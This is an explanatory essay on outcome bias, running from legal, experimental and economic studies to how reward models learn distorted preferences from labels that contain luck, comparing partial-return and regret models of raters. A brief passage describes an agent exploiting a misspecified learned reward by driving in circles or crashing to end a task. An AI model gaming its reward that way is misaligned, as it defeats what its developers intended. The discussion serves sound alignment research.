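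Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally do not review the merits of a decision that company directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal interest in the result. They examine how the directors reached the decision instead of whether the risk was worth taking, so the rule does not require anyone to overcome hindsight bias. Strohmaier and colleagues quote a court's admission that "after the fact litigation is a most imperfect device" for evaluating such decisions. The drawback is that shareholders usually cannot recover their losses from directors who were honest and well informed but chose badly.

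## The loaded die and the narrow defeat: when paying and punishing by results makes sense

Courts try, with mixed success, to ignore results when they judge how carefully someone acted. Elsewhere people often punish and pay one another by results, sometimes for a good reason. If nobody can see how much care someone took, holding them responsible for the result gives them a motive to be careful. That reason disappears when the person who punishes or pays can see the choice itself.

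### A game with three dice

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) separated choices from results using a game played for real money. Player 1 divides $10 between herself and Player 2 by rolling one of three dice. With die A, a roll of 1 to 4 gives her all $10, a 5 splits the money equally, and a 6 gives it all to Player 2. Die B usually produces the equal split and die C usually gives everything to Player 2, but each die can produce all three results. Player 2 can therefore tell what Player 1 intended from the die she chose.

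Player 2 could then add up to $9 to Player 1's money or take up to $9 away, at no cost to himself. He committed in advance to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out these responses in only one game in ten, and both players knew this. Player 1 could usually be selfish without being punished, so Player 2 had less reason to think that she had picked a fair die only out of fear.

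Thirty pairs played this version. On average, Player 2 gave $4.29 less when the result was selfish than when it was fair, but only $1.47 less when Player 1 had chosen the selfish die rather than the fair one. Eleven of the 30 Player 2s responded to the result alone, 14 to both the result and the choice, and none to the choice alone. The other five gave $9 whatever happened. Almost all of them must have understood the dice, since 28 of the 30 explained their guess about Player 1's choice by each die's most likely result.

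Some of the result's effect may not come from blame, because a Player 2 who ends up with nothing may just want the two payoffs to be closer. To measure this, another 30 pairs used a single die that made all three results equally likely, so Player 1 had no choice. Player 2 still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result. The remaining $2.12 of the effect appeared only when Player 1 had some control over the roll. In a third version, Player 1 decided directly how to split the money.

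| Influence on Player 2's response | Selfish rather than fair | Generous rather than fair |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's choice of die | −$1.47 | Not significant |
| The result, when Player 1 had no control | −$2.17 | +$2.53 |
| Extra effect of the result when Player 1 had some control | −$2.12 | Not significant |
| Cushman and colleagues' estimate of the combined effect | −$5.83 | +$2.53 |
| Actual response when Player 1 decided the split | −$5.76 | +$2.33 |

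Player 2 already knew which die Player 1 had chosen, so the roll gave him no new information about her. But his response differs from the ratings in the bypass case, because nobody asked him to rate her decision. He could have thought she chose well and still wanted her to have less money.

### Punishment as a lesson

Cushman and colleagues suggest that the extra effect of control comes from a habit that is useful in longer relationships. Punishing someone for an accident can teach them to be more careful, but only if they can influence what happens. Judging by results also protects against people who lie about their intentions. People may have followed the habit in the game even though neither reason applied there, since strangers played it once, anonymously and with the choice of die in plain view.

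If people punish accidents in order to change behaviour, accidents should matter less when people are only deciding whom to deal with. *To Punish or to Leave* tests this with a version of the game that uses two dice, one likely to give a selfish result and the other a fair one. Some participants could take or give money, while others decided whether to keep the same partner for another round. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a dissertation that defends the teaching theory, reports that accidental results affected punishment but had almost no effect on the choice of partner.

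That finding seems to conflict with Baron and Hershey's experiment on the two decks of cards, in which students became less willing to let an unlucky partner choose for them again. The results may have differed because people wanted to know whether a partner was selfish in one case and whether a partner chose well in the other. Picking the selfish die immediately shows that someone is selfish, but working out who chose well between the decks takes some calculation, and the students may have used the result instead.

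*Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) tested the role of control with 731 Americans. In one story, a doctor can treat a patient's hearing problem with option A, which has a 66% chance of a full recovery, or option B, which has a 33% chance. If the treatment fails, the doctor can publish a prestigious paper, so he has a selfish reason to prefer B. In one version he chooses A, and in the other he has to use A because he learns that the patient is allergic to the medicine for B.

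People punished someone more for causing a bad result if he had freely made the right choice than if he had no alternative, although they judged his character to be better when he chose freely. Martin and Cushman explain this by causation. A doctor who could have done otherwise seems more responsible for causing the failure, even though his choice is better evidence of good intentions.

The teaching theory explains why people go easier on the doctor with no alternative, since he could not have acted differently. The lesson for the other doctor is less clear. He already picked the better treatment, so if punishment changed his behaviour at all, his next patient would do worse.

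The theory works better as a defence of a general rule than of any one punishment. Suppose that die B gives the equal split on four of its six faces and each of the other results on one, and that Player 1 loses $4.29 whenever the result is selfish. She would lose $2.86 on average by choosing die A and about $0.72 by choosing die B, so the rule discourages choosing the selfish die. But it punishes one in six of the people who choose die B, and a third of those who choose die A go unpunished.

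None of this makes such punishments fair, and Cushman does not claim it does. In the Harvard Gazette's *What really matters* (2009), he suggests that ordinary people and policymakers should ask whether focusing on intent might be fairer.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Economists make a similar argument about pay. If an employer cannot see how hard someone works, the worker can do less and still earn the same fixed wage. Paying by results gives the worker a reason to make an effort. But results also depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept it. The employer therefore has to weigh the stronger incentive against the extra pay.

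In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström derived the exact condition under which extra information improves on a contract based on the result alone. This became known as the informativeness principle. The slides for his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), state that anything informative about the agent's choice of action is valuable for setting pay, and that anything uninformative should be left out. Under this principle, a good result earns money only because it is evidence of effort.

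Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, set out a simple version of the model for a company's chief executive:

p = a + δo + u

Here p is the company's performance and a is what the executive contributes. The term o is luck that shareholders can observe, such as the price of oil, and δ is how strongly it affects performance. The last term, u, is luck that they cannot observe. Under standard assumptions, the best pay scheme is

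s = α + β(p − δo) = α + β(a + u)

where α is a fixed salary and β is the executive's share of performance. Suppose that β is 1% and profits rise by $100 million, of which $80 million came from a higher oil price. The executive should get a bonus of $200,000, not $1 million. Paying for the oil price would not make anyone work harder, and it would make the executive's income riskier. Some of the remaining $20 million may also be luck, but nobody can tell how much, so even the best contract rewards a little of it.

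By the same reasoning, results should not count at all when the agent's choice is verifiable, because tying pay to them would only add risk. Holmström's slides give a fixed wage as the ideal contract in this case. The employer can specify the right choice and pay for it, or, as Social Science Space puts it, reward employees who work and punish those who shirk.

The teaching argument also fails when the choice of die is visible. Someone who can see the choice can charge $2.14 for picking die A and nothing for picking die B. This gives Player 1 the same incentive to choose die B as the $4.29 rule, without charging anyone for a bad roll.

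A judge who sees the choice but doesn't know how good it was can still learn from the result. The result can reveal Actor Information, such as a better contract that a manager knew about and passed over. In the dice game, Player 2 knew both the choice and its odds, so neither argument justified what he did.

### Coaches after a one-point game

Basketball coaches come fairly close to meeting this condition when they review their own decisions. A coach knows why he picked his starting line-up and has watched the whole game, so he can judge his choice on much more than whether the team won. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, by the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, examined whether the result influences coaches anyway. Price describes the study in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. In data from more than 20,000 professional games, coaches were 17% more likely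 to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

A heavy defeat is evidence that something is wrong, and a coach may well be right to respond to it. But a team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one. Price reports that narrow winners and narrow losers win nearly the same share of their previous five games, and of their next five. Yet the chance of a new line-up is sharply higher after a one-point loss than after a one-point win, though the evidence about the team hardly differs. Coaches also made more changes after losses that were expected beforehand.

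The economists then looked at opponents' free-throw accuracy, which is a matter of luck that a coach cannot control. A free throw is a shot that nobody may block, given to a player after certain fouls. A team takes about 25 of them in a game and makes 75%. When the opponents made 80% instead of 70%, a difference of about two and a half points, the coach was roughly half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. The effect is small, but the opponents' accuracy is no evidence of how good his line-up was.

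Price finds no sign that coaches influence how well opponents shoot free throws, although a coach could in principle tell his players to foul poor shooters. If some coaches had this skill, opponents' success rates against a given team would be consistent over time, and they are not. Bookmakers do not predict these rates either, since luck with free throws correlates strongly with the final margin but hardly at all with the margin they expected.

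An earlier version of the study, by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), found that professional football coaches also revised their strategy more after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. According to BYU News, the economists' model implies that hasty changes lead a basketball team to lose about one more game per season.

These results could also reflect bias in the people who judge coaches, rather than in the coaches themselves. Owners often fire coaches who lose, and Price mentions one fired three games into a season. A coach who knows this may change the line-up to show that he is doing something, even if he thinks the old one was fine. Fear of dismissal could distort other choices as well. Cohen, Levy and Sasson (2018), in *Termination Risk and Agency Problems*, point out that people who may soon lose their jobs have less reason to invest in long-term results, and study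 this through coaches' use of first-year players.

### Oil prices and executive pay

Shareholders cannot watch most of what a chief executive does, so they have a better reason than coaches to go by results. But some of an executive's luck is easy to see, and under the informativeness principle, pay should exclude it. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether it does, using data on the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. Oil prices fell sharply at the end of 1985, for example, because Saudi Arabia decided to produce more, a decision no American executive could have brought about.

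They first estimated how much of each company's performance followed from the oil price, then measured how pay responded to that part alone. If boards filtered out the oil price, pay would not respond to it. Across 827 yearly observations, a 1% rise in shareholders' wealth went with a 0.38% rise in the chief executive's pay. When the rise in wealth came from luck with the oil price, pay went up almost as much, by 0.35%.

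A larger sample of 792 big companies from 1984 to 1991 gave similar results for other kinds of luck. Executives' salary and bonus rose by 17 cents for every extra $1,000 of profit, and by 35 cents when exchange rates had caused the extra profit, although the second estimate is much less precise. Boards set salaries and bonuses each year and could have adjusted them for luck.

Boards may reward executives for luck without mistaking it for skill. Bertrand and Mullainathan favour the explanation that executives largely control their own pay, and that shareholders are less likely to object when times are good. Their best evidence is that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33%. If boards simply could not tell luck from skill, it is not obvious why a large shareholder would make so much difference, except perhaps by watching more closely.

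Paying for luck might also serve a purpose. Oil executives could be worth more to rival companies when the price of oil is high, so their employers would have to match better offers. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little support for this, since industries with higher executive turnover did not pay more for luck. Boards might instead want to reward executives who foresee price changes, but the study measured the pay of the average executive, who had foreseen nothing unusual. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* suggests that luck can also make it easier for a company to keep its promises about pay.

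Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, analysed executive pay in more than 200 ways and found no asymmetry between its response to good luck and its response to bad. Earlier evidence from the oil industry had suggested that executives gained from good luck but were protected from bad, because their pay rose in every year that the oil price rose but did not always fall when the price fell. Pay for luck itself became less common in American companies after about 2006, around when new rules made executive pay more transparent.

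The coaches' behaviour looks more like outcome bias, because they reacted to a result that told them almost nothing new. Executive pay is weaker evidence of biased judgement, but it shows that an arrangement can have a sound reason behind it and still keep rewarding luck that everyone can see.

### Choosing what will look good afterwards

Judging by results can also affect decisions before anyone knows the result. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons propose that people prefer choices they expect to feel good about afterwards. People feel better about a cost when success follows, even if the cost made no difference. They should therefore be most willing to pay for a better chance when they are already likely to succeed, which is the opposite of what Lewis and Simmons first predicted.

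They first checked that people judge their own choices this way. In an online study, 403 people imagined holding either 60 or 30 of the 100 tickets in a raffle for a $200 gift card, and buying ten more for $10. Ten tickets add 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, worth $20 on average, so the purchase was equally good for everyone. The winning number was 50, so people who started with 60 tickets would have won anyway, and people who started with 30 lost despite the extra ten. The winners rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7 and the losers 3.18.

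Lewis and Simmons describe the effect on later choices with a formula:

Willingness to pay = (1 − w) × (value added) + w × (value of the final chance)

The weight w is how much a person cares about the likely result as opposed to the improvement. For someone without this bias, w is zero. If the prize is $10 and w is 0.2, raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% adds $1 of expected value and leaves a chance worth $9, so the person would pay 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60. Raising it from 10% to 20% also adds $1 but leaves a chance worth only $2, so the person would pay $1.20.

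In a laboratory experiment, 158 people decided whether to type "ab" many times to improve their chances of winning small prizes. For a $5 gift card, 110 repetitions would raise the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. Across all the prizes, the odds that someone agreed to type were 3.45 times as high when the chances were already good as when they were poor.

People might have wanted to avoid learning that they had typed for nothing, which was more likely when their chances were poor. Lewis and Simmons therefore told 181 others that they would find out in any case whether their decision had affected the result. The preference weakened but did not disappear (the odds were 2.11 times as high). In another study, with 373 people, those who expected to feel equally good about a costly choice whether it succeeded or failed showed no preference for improving good chances. This is some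 of the best evidence that outcome bias is the cause, though it is a correlation.

The bias also drew people towards big prizes. In one test, 114 people could type to raise their chance of winning by 25 percentage points for a small prize or by 5 points for one five times as large. The expected gain was the same, but the odds of typing were 2.37 times as high for the large prize.

These experiments concern how people expect to feel about their own choices. None of them tested what people do when someone else will judge them, but someone who expects to be judged by results has a similar reason to prefer cases that will probably end well. Lewis and Simmons gave 422 people hypothetical choices, including whether to use a painful treatment on a patient who might die. The treatment would lower the risk of death from 96% to 91% in one version and from 9% to 4% in the other, so it would save five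 patients in a hundred either way. Across this and seven other scenarios, people were more willing to act when the outlook was already good. Lewis and Simmons suspect that physicians may also be more willing to put patients through unnecessary pain when the patients would probably recover anyway.

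## The safe option and the gamble: what a reward model learns from labels that contain luck

An AI system can learn the same preference for cases that will probably end well from labels influenced by how decisions turned out. How much this distorts the system's choices depends on whether raters score decisions one at a time or choose between two, and on whether the reward model's input includes the outcome.

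### Ratings with a bonus for success

Numerical ratings are the simplest case. (The derivation here is an illustration, not a published result.) Suppose each rater gives decision a a score of q(a) for its quality and adds a bonus b if the outcome is good, which happens with probability p(a). Developers then fit a reward model whose input describes the decision but not the outcome, minimising the squared difference between its scores and the ratings. The best-fitting score is the average rating:

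learned score = q(a) + b × p(a)

The chance of success already counts towards q(a), so the second term counts it again. Lewis and Simmons's formula for how people value their own choices contains a similar term.

In the 1988 surgery experiment, a good outcome raised ratings by 0.70 points on a scale from −3 to 3. If one option succeeds 95% of the time and another 55%, a bonus of that size adds an average of 0.665 points to the first option's score and 0.385 to the second's. This gives the safer option an advantage of 0.28 points that does not reflect its quality. Later studies of the bypass case found outcome effects between 0.37 and 1.36 points, which would put that advantage between 0.15 and 0.54 points.

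The bonus does no harm when the available options are equally likely to succeed, because it raises all their scores by the same amount. Some patients are harder to treat than others, but if the difficulty lowers every option's success rate equally, it doesn't change how the options rank for a given patient. A system that advises on a patient needs only that ranking. If it can also choose which patients to take, the bonus will favour those who are easier to treat.

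When two options have equal success rates, the effects of luck on their labels cancel only on average. Suppose two equally good options each succeed 80% of the time, and each has one label. There is a 32% chance that one succeeds and the other fails, which creates a 0.70-point gap between their labels. With n labels per option, luck adds a standard deviation of b × √(p(1−p)/n) to each option's average label, which is 0.28 points for one label and 0.028 for a hundred.

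Collecting more labels does not remove the bias when the success rates differ. For the options that succeed 95% and 55% of the time, with one label each, the noise from luck in the gap between their labels has a standard deviation of 0.38 points, so a bias of 0.28 is hard to notice. With a hundred labels each, the standard deviation falls to 0.04, but the bias is still 0.28. A reward model rarely gets a hundred labels for one decision, but it pools similar decisions, which has much the same effect.

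The ranking reverses when the better option's advantage in quality is smaller than b times its shortfall in success rate. An operation can be the better choice even though it fails more often, if a success is worth enough. Suppose the riskier operation has a quality of 1.2 and succeeds 55% of the time, while the safer treatment has a quality of 1.0 and succeeds 95% of the time. With b = 0.7, the learned scores are 1.585 and 1.665, so the reward model ranks the worse option higher.

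Raters could avoid this and still take outcomes into account if they adjusted for how likely each outcome was. A rater who added b × (1 − p(a)) after a success and subtracted b × p(a) after a failure would give q(a) on average, because the adjustments would cancel out. Likely successes would raise the rating only slightly, and unlikely ones would raise it a lot. But the rater would need to know p(a), and would then have little need to see the outcome.

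### Choosing between a gamble and a sure thing

Averaging also works if raters score the result instead of the decision, provided they score it at its full worth. Consider a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, against a sure 0. If raters score the two results 1 and −100, the gamble's average score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, which equals its expected value and is far below the sure 0. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that fitting scores by least squares recovers an option's expected utility, which is its worth averaged over whatever the model's input leaves out.

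Real rating scales have a lowest score, though. If that score is −3, a rater has to give the disaster a −3, and the gamble's average becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it now looks better than the sure thing.

Pairwise choices lose the size of the disaster altogether. Suppose raters see how both options turned out and pick the better result. (This example is also an illustration.) They choose the gamble every time it wins, which is 90% of the time. A reward model whose input contains only the two options fits these choices best when it predicts 90%, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a gap in scores:

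r(gamble) − r(sure thing) = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The gamble ends up 2.2 points ahead, although it loses 9.1 on average. The gap would be the same if the disaster lost a million or only 5, even though at 5 the gamble would be the better choice, with an expected value of 0.4.

Allowing for human error can make the problem worse. A model that allows for 10% random answers, as Christiano and colleagues' did, would treat half of the choices against the gamble as random errors, and the fitted gap would rise to ln 17, or about 2.8.

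The problem shrinks a little if raters make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If they choose between results according to the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer a win of 1 to a sure 0 only 73% of the time and almost never prefer the disaster. They then choose the gamble in about 66% of comparisons, and the gap falls to 0.65 but still wrongly favors the gamble.

The next stage of training can magnify the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the policy that training aims at. In this formula, the system's original odds of choosing one option over another are multiplied by exp(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If a system at first chooses the gamble half the time and the gap is ln 9, it will gamble 90% of the time when β is 1 and 99.9% when β is 3.

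Developers often collect several labels for a comparison and keep only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues describe as treating disagreement as noise. If all the raters saw the same outcome, the vote removes individual mistakes but not the effect of luck. If each rater saw a different run of the same gamble, the majority will usually choose the gamble, and most of the disasters will disappear from the data.

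The distortion can also favour the safe option. If the signs are reversed, the gamble loses 1 nine times in ten and wins 100 the other time. It is worth 9.1 on average, but raters who compare results reject it 90% of the time, because comparing results favours the option that wins more often.

### Luck as hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues study a more general problem they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity and facts available to the rater but not to the model. An outcome that only the rater sees fits the definition.

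In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information is extremely valuable to a minority. The company asks users which content they prefer, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out because most users prefer answers without it. Income plays the same role here as luck does in the gamble, since the option that is slightly better in most cases is preferred more often, even though it is much worse in a few.

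They prove that preference learning combines hidden contexts according to a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to each of the other options. If there are unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and the model can give each option any score, the option with the higher Borda count always gets the higher score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, each option's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of options, so the options that win more often on average must have higher scores.

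The ranking of two options can also depend on what else is in the data. Suppose, again as an illustration, that we add nine nearly identical options, each a certain loss of 1, to the gamble and the sure 0. The sure 0 beats all nine every time and beats the gamble 10% of the time, so its Borda count is 9.1/10 = 0.91. The gamble beats each of the ten other options 90% of the time, so its count is 0.90. The reward model now ranks the sure 0 first, although neither option has changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that this sensitivity to near-duplicates is a practical problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

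If hidden context adds random variation to each option independently and with the same distribution, then under mild conditions preference learning ranks the options by expected utility. Luck of this kind is therefore fairly harmless, as it was with ratings. A choice between a sure thing and a gamble breaks the same-distribution condition, because the sure thing has no variation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also simulated a case in which the condition fails. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their face value, and those from 0.8 up were worth either double or nothing, with equal probability. The best option on average was therefore 1.0. But ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed the Borda count, which is 0.55 for the option 1.0 and 0.60 for a sure 0.5. This ranks a safe option above a gamble worth twice as much on average.

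No algorithm can fully solve the problem with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons with hidden context will fail in some cases to rank options by expected utility. The gamble shows why, since a disaster of 5 and a disaster of 100 produce identical labels but call for different choices.

A method can, however, detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method learns a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels favoured helpful answers and half favoured harmless ones, with no indication of which were which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The best version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13.4% of the time,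 but its accuracy on harmless questions was 2 points lower. The hidden context in that test was the purpose of the label. The same method might also flag a gamble whose labels keep disagreeing, though it could not measure how bad the disaster was.

Developers could instead ask people how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected 25,000 such judgements by asking what people would be willing to pay, and report that training on them improved models more than training on comparisons alone. The amount someone would pay to avoid a result shows how bad they think it is, which a choice between results leaves out.

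### When the reward model sees the result

Developers can also include the result in the reward model's input. A video clip of a robot, for example, usually shows what happened as well as what the robot did. The reward model can then give a disaster a low score, and the reinforcement learning algorithm averages the scores as it tries the gamble many times. For this average to be right, the scores must reflect how much better or worse one result is than another.

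Most methods of this kind assume that people prefer the stretch of behaviour with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards actually obtained during it:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(partial return of A − partial return of B)))

*SP3O* (2026) says that most existing work still makes this assumption. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that it can favour a bad decision with a lucky result, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. It also ignores whatever happens after the clip ends. In one of their examples, one clip stops while a car is speeding towards a brick wall, and in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car hasn't hit anything yet.

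They prove that partial return can lose essential information when chance is involved. An agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0 or a risky one that loses 10 half the time and wins the other half. If the win is 11, the risky action is worth +0.5 on average, so it is better than the safe one. If the win is 9, it is worth −0.5, so it is worse. Raters who always prefer the higher partial return will, in both cases, prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. Because the labels are the same, the learner cannot work out which action is best, even from an infinite number of them.

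The labels reveal only what economists call *ordinal* utility, the order in which people rank results. Choosing between risks requires *cardinal* utility, which also measures how far apart the results are. One way to learn it is to ask people to choose between risks. Someone who prefers a coin flip between winning 11 and losing 10 to a sure 0 shows that the win matters more to them than the loss. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that enough choices of this kind determine the reward function well enough to find the best behaviour.

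Raters' mistakes can supply the same information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters make fewer mistakes when two results are further apart in reward, so their error rates show how far apart the results are. Dividing the rewards in the example by ten puts the loss 1 below the safe result. Raters then prefer the safe result to the loss 73.1% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe result 75.0% of the time if the win is 1.1 above it, and 71.1% of the time if the win is 0.9 above it. The learner can infer that the risk is worth taking if raters pick the win over the safe result more often than they pick the safe result over the loss.

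Skalse and colleagues therefore find that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns by watching people act, as long as the robot models their mistakes correctly.

It would be risky to rely on this in practice. Telling a rate of 75.0% from one of 73.1% takes about 4,000 labels for each pair of results. At the original scale the task is impractical, because the formula predicts about one mistake in 60,000 choices between a win of 11 and the safe result, and one in 8,100 if the win is 9. People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the stakes. If raters press the wrong button 1% of the time and are otherwise perfect, every clear preference looks like a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, so the win and the loss seem equally large whatever their real sizes. Skalse and colleagues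 also caution that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data.

### Judging the choice by its regret

Knox and colleagues propose that a learner should assume people judge decisions by regret, meaning the expected reward that the chosen actions gave up compared with the best available ones. The regret of action a in situation s is

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

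Here V*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from that situation if it always acts as well as possible, and Q*(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a longer stretch is the sum over its actions, and the preference formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

If each remaining year of life in the bypass case counts as one unit of reward, operating is worth 13.8 on average and declining is worth 10, so V* is 13.8. Operating has a regret of 0 whether the patient lives or dies, and declining has a regret of 3.8. Partial return, by contrast, is 15 if the operation succeeds, 0 if it fails and 10 if there is no operation.

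Knox and colleagues' formulas also give an exact measure of luck, which is what an action led to (the immediate reward plus the prospects afterwards) minus what it was worth on average beforehand. Luck is 0 − 13.8 = −13.8 years if the patient dies and 15 − 13.8 = +1.2 years if he lives. Over many operations it averages to zero, since 0.08 × 13.8 and 0.92 × 1.2 are both about 1.1. Knox and colleagues use a simpler version of regret for tasks without chance. They suggest it would suit raters who judge what they saw happen, but it leaves luck in, so in risky tasks it has the same flaw as partial return.

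If raters judge by regret, a win of 9 and a win of 11 produce different labels, so the learner can tell them apart even if the raters make no mistakes. When the win is 11, raters prefer the risky action to the safe one even if they see it lose. When the win is 9, they prefer the safe action even if they see the risky one win.

Knox and colleagues prove that this works in general, in the sense that the labels *identify* the best behaviour. The learned reward function may differ from the true one, but the same policies are optimal under both. The proof is short. Regret is never below zero, and it is exactly zero when every action is optimal. The stretches that raters rank highest are therefore the ones made up of optimal actions, and together they contain every optimal action. The theorem assumes that:

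- every possible pair of stretches of a given length appears infinitely often;
- raters pick the one with lower regret more than half the time, and split evenly if the two are equal;
- the learner assumes the same model of the raters and can consider every possible reward function.

The second assumption is the hardest for people to meet. *SP3O* points out that raters who judge by regret must understand how the environment responds to each action, including the odds of each outcome. Knox and colleagues accept that people will find it harder to recognise good decisions in areas they know less about.

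A little outcome bias is enough to violate the assumption. Suppose, as an illustration, that raters judge a decision by its regret but also give luck a fraction c of the weight they give regret. If the win is 11, a losing gamble has a regret of 0 and luck of −10.5, while the safe action has a regret of 0.5 and no luck. Raters wrongly prefer the safe action once c exceeds 0.5/10.5, or about 5%. If the win is 9, they wrongly prefer a winning gamble once c exceeds almost the same value. Above both thresholds, raters who make no other mistakes give the same labels in both cases, so the learner can't tell the cases apart, just as with partial return. The thresholds are low because the two actions differ little in expected value, while the luck is large.

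Knox and colleagues tested both models in simulated grids where an agent could move to a safe square worth 50 or a risky square that gave a win or a loss with equal probability. For each combination of win and loss, they used ten grids with 3,000 labelled pairs each. The simulated raters followed one of the two models, and the learner assumed the same one. The table gives the number of grids in which the agent's behaviour came close to the best possible.

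| Win | Loss | Average value of risky square | Partial return, perfect raters | Partial return, noisy raters | Regret, perfect or noisy raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the win is only 1, the safe square beats both possible results, so the learner only needs to know their order. When the risky square averages 49.5, choosing the wrong square makes almost no difference to the average return. The other two cases are the real test because the win beats the safe square and the safe square beats the loss in both, yet the best choice is to gamble in one and play safe in the other. Partial return failed in both cases with perfect raters. It succeeded in one with noisy raters, but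 it is not clear that the noise was the reason. Under the formula, raters almost never misjudge results that differ by 50 points or more, so 3,000 pairs would contain very few informative mistakes.

Regret also did better when chance played no part. In 100 random grids without risky squares, learners with 30 labels came close to the best behaviour in 83 grids when the labels followed regret and in 73 when they followed partial return. These experiments used simulated raters who followed each model exactly, so they did not test whether real people judge by regret or by results. Knox and colleagues studied that question with human raters and a delivery route.

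Even raters who know the odds can mislead a learner about what they value. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated raters who chose between a robot's possible movements through a crowd by considering all the ways each might turn out. Some of these raters feared rare disasters more than their probability justified, as people often do. In one setting, they treated a 10% chance as if it were about 19%. A learner that assumed raters weigh outcomes by their actual probability made worse choices for these raters than one that also estimated their attitude to risk. The simpler learner can mistake fear of a rare collision for a belief that collisions are worse than they are. But it did better when raters did weigh outcomes by their actual probability.

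### Mistaking verdicts for rewards

Developers can also make the opposite error by assuming that people add up rewards when they are actually judging decisions. The learner then treats a judgment of each choice as a reward for what happened. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences of this error in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

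What the learner approximates in this case is the optimal advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

It is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action, so in the bypass case it is 0 for operating and −3.8 for declining. Others had suggested that human feedback works somewhat like this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) treats a person's feedback as a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour. Two experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* found that people's praise and blame were better explained as comments on actions than as rewards to maximise.

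Using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policies the same as under the true reward. The best action in every situation earns 0 and all others earn less, so the highest possible total is 0, and an agent can reach it only by choosing a best action every time. The agent may also learn faster, because it can see from each score whether it chose well, without waiting for distant consequences. In simulations on 100 grids, Knox and colleagues found that agents did learn faster from the advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was an estimate learned from labels.

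This error is much less dangerous than treating comparisons of results as judgments of decisions, which can make a gamble that loses 9.1 on average look better than a guaranteed 0. Judgments of the decisions themselves are not affected by luck, so adding them up does not introduce any.

Errors in the estimate cause the trouble. Preferences between stretches of equal length depend only on differences in score, so they don't determine whether the best action should score 0, +1 or −1. Adding a constant to every score changes the goal if the task can end early, but not if it always lasts the same number of steps. For example, a delivery van that earns +1 at every step can collect points for ever by driving in circles, while one that loses enough points at every step scores best by ending the delivery as soon as possible, even by crashing.

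Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each situation, a choice that adding a constant to every score cannot change. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the task should end and whether the agent could gain points by returning to where it had started.

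One partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended and fix the reward there at 0. This gives the learner a reference point and moves the best action's score closer to 0, though not all the way. Taking the highest-scoring action each time avoids the problem, but only if people judge decisions. If they judge immediate rewards instead, an agent that acts this way will ignore the future.

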